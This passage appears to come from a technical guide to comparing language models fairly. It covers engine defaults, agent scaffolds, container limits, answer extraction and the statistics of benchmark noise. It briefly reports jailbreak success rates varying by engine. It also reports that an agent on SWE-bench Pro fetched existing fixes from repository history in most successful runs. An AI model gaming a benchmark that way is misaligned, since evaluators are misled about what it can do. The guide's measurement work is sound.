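Rounding can't explain the largest gaps between engines. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on five engines and, as a reference, on Hugging Face's transformers library. They held the weights, number format, prompts and GPU fixed, used greedy decoding, processed one request at a time, and repeated every test with twelve seeds.

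On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with transformers and 61.9% with Ollama, an engine for running models locally. The engine alone caused this 16.6-point spread. Llama 3.1 8B had a spread of 10.2 points, while each of the three Qwen3 models stayed within 0.4 points. Most combinations of model and engine gave the same GSM8K score in all twelve repeats, so an evaluator using only one engine would not have noticed the differences between engines. The spread was about as large at temperature 0.7, and slightly larger on a different type of GPU.

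Pape and colleagues traced most of the largest gaps to two defaults. Some chat templates begin with a special token that marks the start of the text. Ollama added a second one, even though the researchers had set it to leave the prompt unchanged. LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. This is a bad setting for arithmetic because a solution has to repeat the same numbers. The table shows how many points each correction added on GSM8K.

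| Model and engine | Gap to transformers | Removing the extra start token | Turning off the repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Ollama | 16.6 | +7.4 | +11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 9.9 | +8.3 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LMDeploy | 4.9 | +4.7 | not applicable |

For Llama on Ollama and DeepSeek on LMDeploy, the corrections account for nearly all of the gap. For DeepSeek on Ollama, they add up to more than the gap, so the two effects probably overlap. The extra token made no difference to Qwen3 4B, whose template has no start token. An engine default can therefore create a treatment bias by harming one model but not another on the same engine.

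Numerical drift remained after these corrections, and it had no consistent direction. On GPQA-Diamond, turning off prefix caching raised the DeepSeek model's score by 3.5 points (seven questions) on Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 on llama.cpp. LMDeploy broke exact ties between tokens arbitrarily, and making it always pick the same token lowered the model's score by 3.5 points. The drift rarely changed a ranking. In 19 of 20 pairings of an engine with a benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as they did with transformers. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen3 4B trailed the DeepSeek model by 0.5 points, whereas it led by 2.5 with transformers.

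The engine also affects measured safety. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts that try to get harmful answers out of a model, attacks on the DeepSeek model had success rates that differed by 8.9 points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks on every engine. Pape and colleagues looked for causes only on GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond, so the 8.9 points could come from a correctable default, drift or both. A difference of that size between two models' jailbreak rates is weak evidence that one model is safer if they ran on different engines.

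Readers often can't tell which engine a paper used. Pape and colleagues found 9,018 papers from leading conferences between 2023 and 2025 whose authors ran open models themselves. Among the 2,257 that released no code, only 36% named the engine. Of the papers with working code repositories, 1,778 didn't specify the software environment.

### Tests across clusters and evaluation frameworks

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the whole setup at once by running the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs and memory. On AIME 2024, OpenRS-1.5B's score varied by up to 8 points between clusters and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B's by up to 6, even after averaging over several seeds. With ten seeds per cluster, sampling noise alone would typically produce a difference of four or five points between the highest and lowest of the five scores. The 8-point difference is therefore probably partly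 due to hardware, while the 6-point difference could easily be chance.

The paper also compared two evaluation frameworks, lighteval and evalchemy, which are programs that build the prompts, call the engine and mark the answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% in both. S1.1-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, scored 22.2% in lighteval and 17.7% in evalchemy. The paper describes such differences as generally 1 to 2 points, but this one is 4.5. Over three runs of 30 AIME problems, that amounts to four answers out of 90, which is too few to tell whether the framework caused the difference. A 4-point lead on AIME is therefore weak evidence that one model is better when the two scores come from different frameworks and only a few runs.

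### When the model is an agent

An agent works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a command line and reading their output. The scaffold, or harness, is the program that supplies the tools, controls the model's input at each step, handles errors and determines when to stop.

Changing the scaffold can change a score more than changing the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collect examples. SWE-bench Pro asks agents to solve programming problems in real code repositories. On the leaderboard of the company Morph, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems with a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other when all of them used SEAL. (The absolute scores need caution, because OpenAI's *Separating signal from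 noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.)

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that runs many agents under common conditions, found even larger gaps on a small subset of the related benchmark SWE-bench Verified. As Zhang and colleagues report, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for programming, and 34% with the project's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 percentage points. Because these gaps are between a specialised scaffold and a general one, an evaluator should expect smaller gaps between two good coding scaffolds.

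Public scaffolds come from different teams and differ in many ways at once, so Zhang and colleagues ran their own experiment. They tested three models with three increasingly sophisticated scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
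| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

A different model ranks first under each scaffold. The paper counts six ranking reversals among nine comparisons, but these are weaker evidence than the scaffold's effect on scores. A lead of 0.5 points is one success in 200 attempts, and even the largest lead in the table, 5 points, could be noise with so few tasks. By contrast, every model gained between 8.5 and 13 points from the minimal scaffold to the full one. The researchers also picked models that were close together on a public leaderboard, so their finding that scaffolds matter more than models applies only to models with similar scores.

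Agent scores are noisy even with a fixed scaffold. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

### Memory, time limits and internet access

An agent's commands run inside a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processor time. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how much that share affects benchmark scores. Anthropic ran one Claude model with one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource configurations. The strictest gave each container exactly the resources that the benchmark recommends and killed it as soon as it used more. The configuration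 with no limit scored 6 points higher than the strictest.

The gain had two causes. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score barely moved because most of the agents that had crashed were not on track to solve their tasks. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points. With more memory, agents could install large software packages or run heavy tests, which allowed solutions that the tighter limits had ruled out.

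A container's resource limit can favour one model over another, because a tight limit rewards agents that use few resources and a generous one rewards agents that make good use of more. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing the usual Python data-science packages, which exhausts a small container before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed.

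The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Giving the tasks five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic concludes that readers should distrust leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards until the setups are documented and matched. Its staff also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but they haven't measured this.

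Infrastructure can determine which tasks are included in a score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because it couldn't get the other 23 to work. If those 23 were harder than average, leaving them out raised the scores.

An agent with internet access may also look up the solution. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model, examined successful runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of them the agent had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. After Cursor hid the repositories' history and restricted internet access, Opus fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, so Opus's lead grew from 12 points to 19. Two agent scores are comparable only if both agents had the same access to the internet and the repositories' history.

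### Comparing models or whole systems

Because the scaffold contributes so much, some evaluators argue for comparing whole systems, each model with its own best scaffold. People use whole systems, so a better scaffold is a real improvement for them. A shared scaffold, like a shared prompt, can also suit one model badly. Zhang and colleagues cite a scaffold that the company LangChain tuned for one model and that scored lower with another. Epoch AI says that measuring the most advanced capabilities requires leading products such as Claude Code, although this makes results harder to reproduce.

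When a benchmark scores a whole system, readers can't tell how much of the score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Suppose a laboratory releases a new checkpoint with a new scaffold, and the pair scores ten points higher than the old pair. The old checkpoint might have gained the same ten points from the new scaffold. Zhang and colleagues accept that deployed agents combine a model and a scaffold, but argue that a ranking of models has to isolate the model's contribution.

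As with prompts, the choice depends on the claim. Someone choosing a coding agent should compare complete products under the time and cost limits they will face in use. Testing a claim about post-training requires running both checkpoints in the same scaffold, and Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models with at least two scaffolds. If the new checkpoint leads by a similar margin in both scaffolds, the scaffold probably doesn't explain the lead. If it leads only in the scaffold its developers used during training, the gain may be specific to that scaffold.

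### What to record and hold fixed

The following list combines recommendations from Verma, Pape and colleagues, Anthropic and Zhang and colleagues.

| Part of the setup | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | exact checkpoint and revision, number format, any compression of the weights |
| Prompt | the exact tokens that reach the model, including special tokens |
| Engine | name and version, attention backend, caching, batch size, all sampling settings including penalties |
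| Hardware | type and number of GPUs |
| Hosted model | provider, model identifier, date, request settings, any version code in the response |
| Scaffold | version, tools, limits on steps and time, rules for retries and for shortening the context |
| Agent's environment | guaranteed and maximum memory and processor time, internet access, access to repository history |
| Results | the mark for every question and run, the number of infrastructure errors |

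Everything except the model should be the same on both sides of a comparison, apart from settings the evaluator has deliberately tuned for each model. If a published baseline doesn't name its engine, Pape and colleagues advise rerunning it on the same engine as the new model instead of copying its score. A shared engine can still have a default that harms only one of the models, so the evaluator has to inspect the tokens and sampling settings the engine actually used. The evaluator can also run a few hundred questions through a second engine. A large gap between the two engines' scores points to a hidden setting, which the evaluator should find before comparing models.

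For agent evaluations, Anthropic recommends setting a container's guaranteed resources separately from the limit at which the system kills it, with enough room between the two to absorb brief peaks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, setting the limit at three times the recommended resources removed most of the crashes without measurably changing the score. The evaluator should also decide in advance whether to rerun a task after an infrastructure error, and apply that rule to both models.

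Evaluators can't control much of this when the model runs on a company's servers, because the provider can change the engine, the hardware or the model itself without notice. They can still alternate requests between the two models, so that both run under similar conditions, and repeat the comparison on several days. They should report the test dates with the result, since the same model name may later refer to a different system.

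## Extracting and marking the answer

A program finds the final answer in a model's output and decides whether it is right. Errors at this step can change the score for the same outputs by tens of points. They distort a comparison when one model's writing style causes more of them than another's.

### Finding the answer

The simplest extraction rule takes the last number in the text. A boxed-answer rule takes the contents of LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command, which many maths prompts ask the model to use. A fixed-marker rule takes whatever follows an agreed string, such as "Final answer:" or the four hash signs that precede the answer in GSM8K's own solutions. On multiple-choice tests, an option-letter rule looks for a letter from A to D. Evaluators often chain several rules, trying the next when one finds nothing.

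Suppose a bakery makes 48 rolls, sells three quarters of them and gives away 5 of the rest. A model writes:

> The bakery sells 36 rolls, which leaves 12. The answer is 12 − 5 = 7. #### 7 rolls left out of 48

| Rule | Answer returned | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Last number | 48 | 0 |
| First number after "the answer is" | 12 | 0 |
| First number after the hash signs | 7 | 1 |
| Contents of the box | nothing | 0 |

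If the model had stopped after "= 7", the last-number rule would have been right and the hash-sign rule would have found nothing.

To measure the effect on a real benchmark, Verma generated one set of Qwen3-8B answers to the 1,319 GSM8K questions and marked it with three different rules. The last-number rule gave an accuracy of 90.37% and the hash-sign rule 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign before falling back on the last number, gave 54.59%. It often picked up intermediate arithmetic, like the 12 in the bakery example. The last-number rule found 33 more correct answers than the hash-sign rule on this set of outputs, but it might do worse on a model that habitually ends with a remark containing a different number.

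Extracting option letters can cause similar problems. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. On one benchmark, the security model Primus-Merged replied with explanations instead of letters, and the marking program took the first option letter that appeared in each explanation. The model scored 48 points below its peers. On another, a faulty length setting made every request to GPT-5.4 fail, but the program still marked a few letters in the error messages as correct and reported a score of 0.3%. With a working setting, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

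### Comparing it with the reference

A program that compares strings character by character marks "0.5" wrong when the reference is "1/2". Most evaluators therefore normalise both answers first, for example by removing commas, currency signs and units. For maths, they can also use a symbolic checker such as Math-Verify, which parses both answers into mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal.

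A model's score can depend more on how strictly its answers are matched to the reference than on what it knows. RedSage-Bench, one of the audited cybersecurity benchmarks, reports several metrics for the same responses without specifying which is official. Exact match requires the whole response to equal the reference, while prefix match requires only that the response begin with it. Berriche and colleagues found that Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match. If a paper reports only "accuracy on RedSage-Bench", readers can't tell which metric it used.

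### Scoring multiple choice by token probability

Scoring a multiple-choice test by the model's probabilities avoids having to extract an answer from generated text. The program adds "Answer:" after the question and options, then takes as the model's answer whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" has the highest probability of being the next token.

This works only if the model would put the letter at that position. A post-trained model using its chat template may instead start with "The correct answer is C". It then gives almost all the probability to "The" and very little to the four letters. If "A" gets 0.4% and "C" gets 0.2%, the program records A, even though the model would have answered C.

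Verma tested four ways of scoring one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question.

| How the program reads the answer | Prompt | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter extracted from written answer | chat template, no examples | 77.20 |
| Letter extracted from written answer | chat template, five examples | 75.20 |
| Probabilities of the options | no template, five examples | 75.80 |
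| Probabilities of the letters as first token | chat template | 21.10 |

Random guessing would give 25%, so the last score is not evidence of the model's knowledge. The other three scores are within two points of each other, and the prompts also differ, so that small spread can't be attributed to the scoring alone.

The mismatch between template and scoring position lowered Qwen's score by 56 points compared with scoring its written answers, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by only 12.6 and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6. A leaderboard that used this same method for all three models would still give Mistral an advantage of about 54 points over Qwen.

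Even without an obvious mismatch, the two methods can disagree about which model is better. On RedSage-Bench, Berriche and colleagues found that Qwen3.6 beat Gemma-4 85.9% to 45.7% when a rule extracted the letter from written answers, but Gemma-4 won 86.6% to 59.2% with probability scoring. They don't consider either method better in general. But people use post-trained models by reading what they write, so scoring written answers is closer to measuring what is usually claimed about these models, provided that the extraction works for both. The two methods' scores differed by 27 points for Qwen3.6 and 41 for Gemma-4, and gaps that large are a reason to read a model's answers before publishing either score.

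### Which errors cancel

Crayton's identity implies that if the program misses the same small share of both models' right answers, the lead shrinks slightly but the order stays the same. Unequal shares can reverse the order. Suppose A answers 80% of the questions correctly and B 70%. If the program passes no wrong answers but misses 15% of A's right ones and 1% of B's, A scores 68.0% and B scores 69.3%, which ranks the weaker model first.

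Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how much these errors differ between models. They prompted 36 open models to end their responses on 15 tests with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They compared rule-based marks with those of a larger language model that could see the reference answers. Across 3,212 human annotations, people agreed with the larger model's marks 97.5% of the time.

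Failure rates depended on the model family, its size and the task. On maths, Llama-3 70B broke the requested format in more than 60% of its answers and Qwen-3 32B in about 20%. Some of these failures may be answers cut off by the 2,048-token limit. On multiple-choice tests, medium and large models almost always produced an answer that the rule could extract. When the task was to find an answer in a passage, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 followed the format almost perfectly, while small Llama-3 models often didn't.

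The table shows how many points each model lost because the rule found no answer, and how many it lost because the comparison rejected a correct answer. The last column is the average change in rank among the 36 models.

| Model and task | No answer found | Right answer rejected | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, maths | 1.2 | 10.6 | down 0.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B, maths | 1.1 | 9.7 | up 0.4 |
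| Llama-3 70B, maths | 29.0 | 1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 | down 17.6 |

The Gemma models lost 11 to 12 points on maths but kept their rankings, because many other models lost about as much. Llama-3 70B lost 30 points and fell 13 places. Gemma-3 27B also rose almost five places on multiple choice, although its score hardly changed, because the rule lowered other models' scores.

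The Qwen row shows that marking can be badly wrong even when few answers are unreadable. The extraction rule found an answer almost every time, but the marking step then rejected a correct answer on about a quarter of all questions. Qwen-3 4B lost only 3.2 points on the same tests, so a study of whether larger Qwen models do better would have understated the improvement by about 20 points.

Marking errors also affect the scores of recent frontier models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on unseen problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad. The marking program compared lists of answers by position, so one missing or extra line could cause every answer after it to be marked wrong. Removing item labels and similar clutter raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash's from 49.6 to 56.4, which put Gemini ahead of GPT-5.6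 Sol, whose score stayed at 52.2. With only 14 tasks, neither GPT's original lead over Gemini nor Gemini's later one is secure, but a correction that adds 14 points to one model and none to another would matter on any benchmark.

### When a better parser changes little

Large parsing errors don't always change a ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks, and ranks 15 open models on English and Korean questions. The original program failed to extract an answer from 97.99% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean responses, compared with 13.33% of its English ones. Improved Korean rules reduced the failure rate to 1.14%, yet the rank correlation between the old and new Korean results was 0.99.

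The models ranged from 4 to 80 billion parameters, so many of them were probably far apart in score, and the improved parser made a large difference to only a few. With 15 models, the correlation between two rankings is still 0.99 if one model overtakes two others and nothing else changes. Most of the remaining difference came from correcting Gemma-3-4B's rank. The old parser was good enough for a broad ranking, but not for comparing Gemma-3-4B with a close rival in Korean.

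Parsing therefore deserves the most attention when the lead is small, when the answers are free text or formulas, and when the models have learned different answer formats, as a base model and its post-trained version nearly always have. As with truncated answers, recovering a model's unreadable responses can raise its score by at most their share of all responses. This limit doesn't cover answers that the program misread or wrongly rejected, so the evaluator also needs to read some of the answers marked wrong.

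### Unanswered questions and the denominator

When the program finds no answer, the evaluator can count the question as wrong or leave it out of the average. Leaving it out can produce misleading scores. In one task of the cybersecurity benchmark CTI-Bench, the program found an answer in only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses. Both were correct, so the benchmark's formula, which leaves out the other responses, gave 100.0%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. Neither figure measures the model's skill, since it scored 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompt, generation and marking.

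The same problem affected nine of the ten models on AthenaBench, a related benchmark. Counting unreadable responses as maximally wrong lowered those nine models' scores by a median of 55.9 points and a maximum of 85.4.

An unanswered question may also be a deliberate abstention, and post-training can change how often a model abstains. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a test of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 "not attempted", while DeepSeek-R1, which had further reinforcement learning for reasoning, left 81. These counts include every response without an extractable answer, so they mix abstentions with parsing failures.

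To separate knowledge from willingness to answer, Tu and colleagues compared accuracy on the questions that both models attempted. It rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, so R1's gain didn't come only from answering more often. Between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a Qwen2.5 32B model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, unattempted questions fell from 2,492 to 76, but accuracy on the questions both attempted barely changed (17.4% and 17.5%). Any lucky guesses on the newly attempted questions would still raise the fine-tuned model's score over the whole test.

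Marking abstentions as errors rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Model A declines the other 40 and scores 60. Model B guesses on them, gets 4 right and 36 wrong, and scores 64.

| Scoring rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers over all questions | 60% | 64% |
| Correct answers over attempted questions | 100% | 64% |
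| One point per correct answer, minus a quarter per wrong one | 60 | 55 |

Dividing by attempted questions creates the opposite incentive, since a model could answer only the few questions it was surest of. A penalty balances the two. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points and an abstention scores zero, a model with a chance $q$ of being right gains by answering only when $q-c(1-q)>0$, or

$$q>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

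With a penalty of a quarter point, the threshold is 20%. B's guesses were right only 10% of the time, so they lowered its score. The prompt has to state the penalty, because otherwise a model can't take it into account.

A benchmark without a penalty can still report the shares of correct, wrong, declined and unreadable answers. Readers can then recalculate the score under any of these rules and see whether a gain came with more wrong answers.

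### Symbolic checkers, matching models and hand checks

A symbolic checker takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it needs an extracted answer and works only for maths. The alternative is to give another language model the question, the full response and the reference answer, and ask whether the response matches the reference. This is easier than judging an open-ended answer without a reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained a small text classifier (210 million parameters) for this task. The table shows how often each method gave the same mark as the larger model that supplied the study's reference labels.

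| Test | Extraction rule | Qwen-3 14B | Small trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.1 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| GPQA | 68.0 | 95.3 | 93.5 |
| GSM8K | 94.4 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| MATH | 73.3 | 93.6 | 93.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 87.7 | 90.5 | 89.8 |

The rule did poorly on MATH even though it used Math-Verify, a symbolic checker, for the maths tests. Both matching models did much better there, but the difference between them means little, because the reference labels are imperfect and the classifier was trained on labels from the same model that supplied the reference. The AIME figures are less impressive than they look, because several weak methods reached 80%, apparently by marking nearly every answer as wrong.

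A general-purpose matching model can be too small to mark answers reliably. Qwen-3 0.6B, used without extra training, agreed with the reference on only 50.2% of MMLU answers. Calling the classifier only when the extraction rule found no answer saved computation but helped little on multiple choice. Agreement there rose from 88.8% to 90.5%, compared with 97.7% when the classifier marked everything. The rule's worst errors on multiple choice came when it had found an answer, so the classifier was not called to correct them.

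Partial credit for similar wording can also narrow the gap between models' scores. The automatic score for the linguistics problems combines exact matches with the overlap of characters between answer and reference. When members of the Olympiad's jury graded five of the systems, their ranking matched the automatic one, but their scores were further apart. The jury gave the best system 79.5 and the worst 2.5, while the automatic scores were 75.1 and 14.6. Some of the difference arises because the jury also marked explanations. Sánchez and colleagues attribute some of it to the credit for overlapping characters, which raises the scores of weak answers.

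Of these methods, only hand-checking can show whether the others work on the models being tested. For BenchHub, people read 160 responses from which the improved program still couldn't extract an answer, and only two contained a valid answer. That is good evidence that the program was no longer losing many answers overall, but the check covered only about ten responses per model, so it could have missed a problem specific to one model.

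In a comparison of two models, the checker should sample each model's answers separately and read them without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include answers that the program couldn't read as well as those it marked wrong. If the program failed 30% of model A's answers, and 5 of 50 sampled failures were right, A's score is about 3 points too low. A few answers marked right are worth checking too, since an extraction rule can pick up the correct number by accident.

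Evaluators can do all this after the run if they save the full responses. Marking the saved text with a second method takes little extra work, and the questions on which the two methods disagree are the best ones to read. Evaluators should develop the rules on a separate set of questions and apply the final version to both models. Sánchez and colleagues developed their clean-up program on an older set of linguistics problems, so they didn't fit it to the answers it would later mark.

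### Should a format failure count against a model?

The BenchHub evaluation counts a response without an extractable answer as wrong, on the grounds that a Korean-language model should be able to follow the requested format in Korean. A program that passes the model's output to other software also needs to be able to extract the answer.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is a useful skill, but argue that it shouldn't affect a measurement of knowledge or mathematics. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks was meant to test format, and used a language model to extract answers whatever their layout. Extracting answers this way is the better default for a benchmark that claims to measure a subject, because under strict scoring, formatting can decide a comparison that readers will take to be about mathematics or security.

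The distinction matters more after post-training, which directly changes how models format their answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and asked for the answer on a specific final line. After supervised fine-tuning, 24% of one model's answers lacked that line. Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward cut the share to 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards left it flat. A strict parser would have made much of that improvement in formatting look like a gain in reasoning.

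They avoided this by reading the requested line first and searching the rest of the text only when that line was missing. They also reported how often they had to search. On a separate set of Greek language tasks, they scored the answers both strictly and leniently. The lenient score is better for claims about reasoning or knowledge, as long as a hand check confirms that the lenient rule isn't passing wrong answers. The strict score is more useful to someone who plans to feed the model's answers into other software. The difference between the two estimates how much the model's score drops because of formatting.

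## Deciding how many questions and runs are needed

Even when the prompt, software and marking are fair to both models, chance affects the gap between their scores. An evaluator can estimate the size of this effect from the marks on individual questions, and use the estimate to decide whether a comparison needs more questions or more answers to each question.

### Standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited data would give. If a model answers $N$ questions once each and gets a share $p$ of them right, its standard error is

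$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

A score of 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.0 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 66% to 74%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

To compare two models, the evaluator divides the gap between their scores by the standard error of the gap, which gives a z-score. By convention, the gap is statistically significant if the z-score is beyond 1.96 in either direction, which would happen about 5% of the time if the models were equally good.

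### Data noise and prediction noise

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, by Sida Wang of Meta, splits the variance (the squared standard deviation) of model A's marks into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{x}\big[\operatorname{E}_{\epsilon}[A]\big]}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\epsilon}[A]\big]}_{\text{prediction}}.$$

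Here $x$ is the question and $\epsilon$ is the randomness in the model's answer. Data variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and prediction variance measures how much its score varies on the same question. If a model's chances of success on three questions are 100%, 50% and 0%, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.17 is data variance and 0.08 is prediction variance.

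If the model answers each question $K$ times, the standard error of its average score becomes

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{data}}+V_{\text{pred}}/K}{N}}.$$

Sampling more answers to each question reduces only the prediction variance. It gives a more precise estimate of the model's chance of answering each benchmark question correctly, but no information about other questions. Wang imagines two models that always give the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions, where one gets 50 right and the other 52. Every rerun would show the same two-point lead, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it.

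New questions reduce both kinds of noise, so for a fixed number of answers, asking a new question is always better than repeating an old one. Messing tested this on MMLU by simulating different ways to allocate the same number of model calls. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used new questions first and then varied the prompt wording. Repeated answers are useful mainly when the benchmark has no more questions, as is usual with a fixed test.

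### Comparing models question by question

Suppose A scores 70% and B scores 73% on the same 500 questions, with one answer each:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 310 | 40 |
| **A wrong** | 55 | 95 |

An unpaired comparison uses only the two averages and treats them as independent:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30+0.73\times0.27}{500}}=2.9\text{ points}.$$

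That treatment overstates the noise, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. A paired comparison uses the difference between the two marks on each question, so the 405 questions on which the models got the same mark contribute no difference. With $q_A=40/500$ for the questions that only A got right and $q_B=55/500$ for those that only B got right,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{q_A+q_B-(q_A-q_B)^2}{500}}=1.9\text{ points}.$$

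The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −2.6 to 8.6 points unpaired and from −0.8 to 6.8 paired. Both intervals include zero, so neither comparison shows that B is better. A sign test leads to the same conclusion. If each of the 95 questions on which the models differed were a fair coin toss, the split would be at least as uneven as 55 to 40 about 15% of the time.

The benefit of sampling more answers depends on how the paired variance divides into data and prediction noise. The table shows the standard error of the gap, in points, for two possible divisions.

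| Answers per question | 80% prediction noise | 80% data noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| unlimited | 0.9 | 1.7 |

If the lead stayed at 3 points, four answers per question would make it significant in the first case, with a z-score of 2.4. In the second case, no number of answers per question would be enough, so the evaluator would need more questions. The lead may not stay at 3 points, since part of it may have been luck.

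### How noisy benchmarks are in practice

In 2024 Evan Miller applied the distinction between data noise and prediction noise to language models and recommended averaging repeated answers. Wang notes that Miller did not measure how much averaging helps. Wang measures this using millions of scores on individual questions, covering more than 100,000 pairs of models. The example below uses HumanEval, an older test of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them.

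| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Combining pairing with averaging reduces noise far more than the small reduction from either alone. Pairing removes most of the data noise, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions. The remaining noise is mostly prediction noise, which averaging can reduce.

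Wang found that paired prediction noise is usually larger than paired data noise. On MATH500, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. The gap was even larger when Wang used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. With one answer per task, the comparison had a z-score of 1.7, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

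Differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance in Messing's MMLU data, which seems to suggest the opposite. But Messing was estimating the accuracy of individual models, and a hard set of questions makes those estimates too low. Much of that error cancels in a paired comparison because both models answer the same questions.

Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem of noisy scores. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, total noise was about the same at temperatures 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it was prediction noise at 0.8 and data noise at 0.2. Averaging over repeated runs therefore removes less noise at the lower temperature.

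Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published averages. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired gap is roughly the standard error of one model's score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. In the worked example, the rule gives 2.0 points, close to the exact 1.9. The actual standard error is larger than the rule gives when the models are close to random guessing on multiple choice, and smaller when they are nearly identical.

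### Variation between runs

To measure prediction noise directly, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the nine reasoning models from their temperature tests 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed, on AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems) and MATH500. Their text gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, but their main results table, which includes the same nine models, gives 3.2 to 7.7 points on AIME, 2.7 to 5.7 on AMC and 0.2 to 1.4 on MATH500.

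The difference in settings can't explain a standard deviation of 15 points. The table comes from three to ten runs at each model's best temperature, while the seed study used one temperature for all models. At any temperature, though, prediction noise is greatest when a model has a 50% chance of solving every problem, and even then the standard deviation of a run is only $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points, on AIME and 7.9 on AMC.

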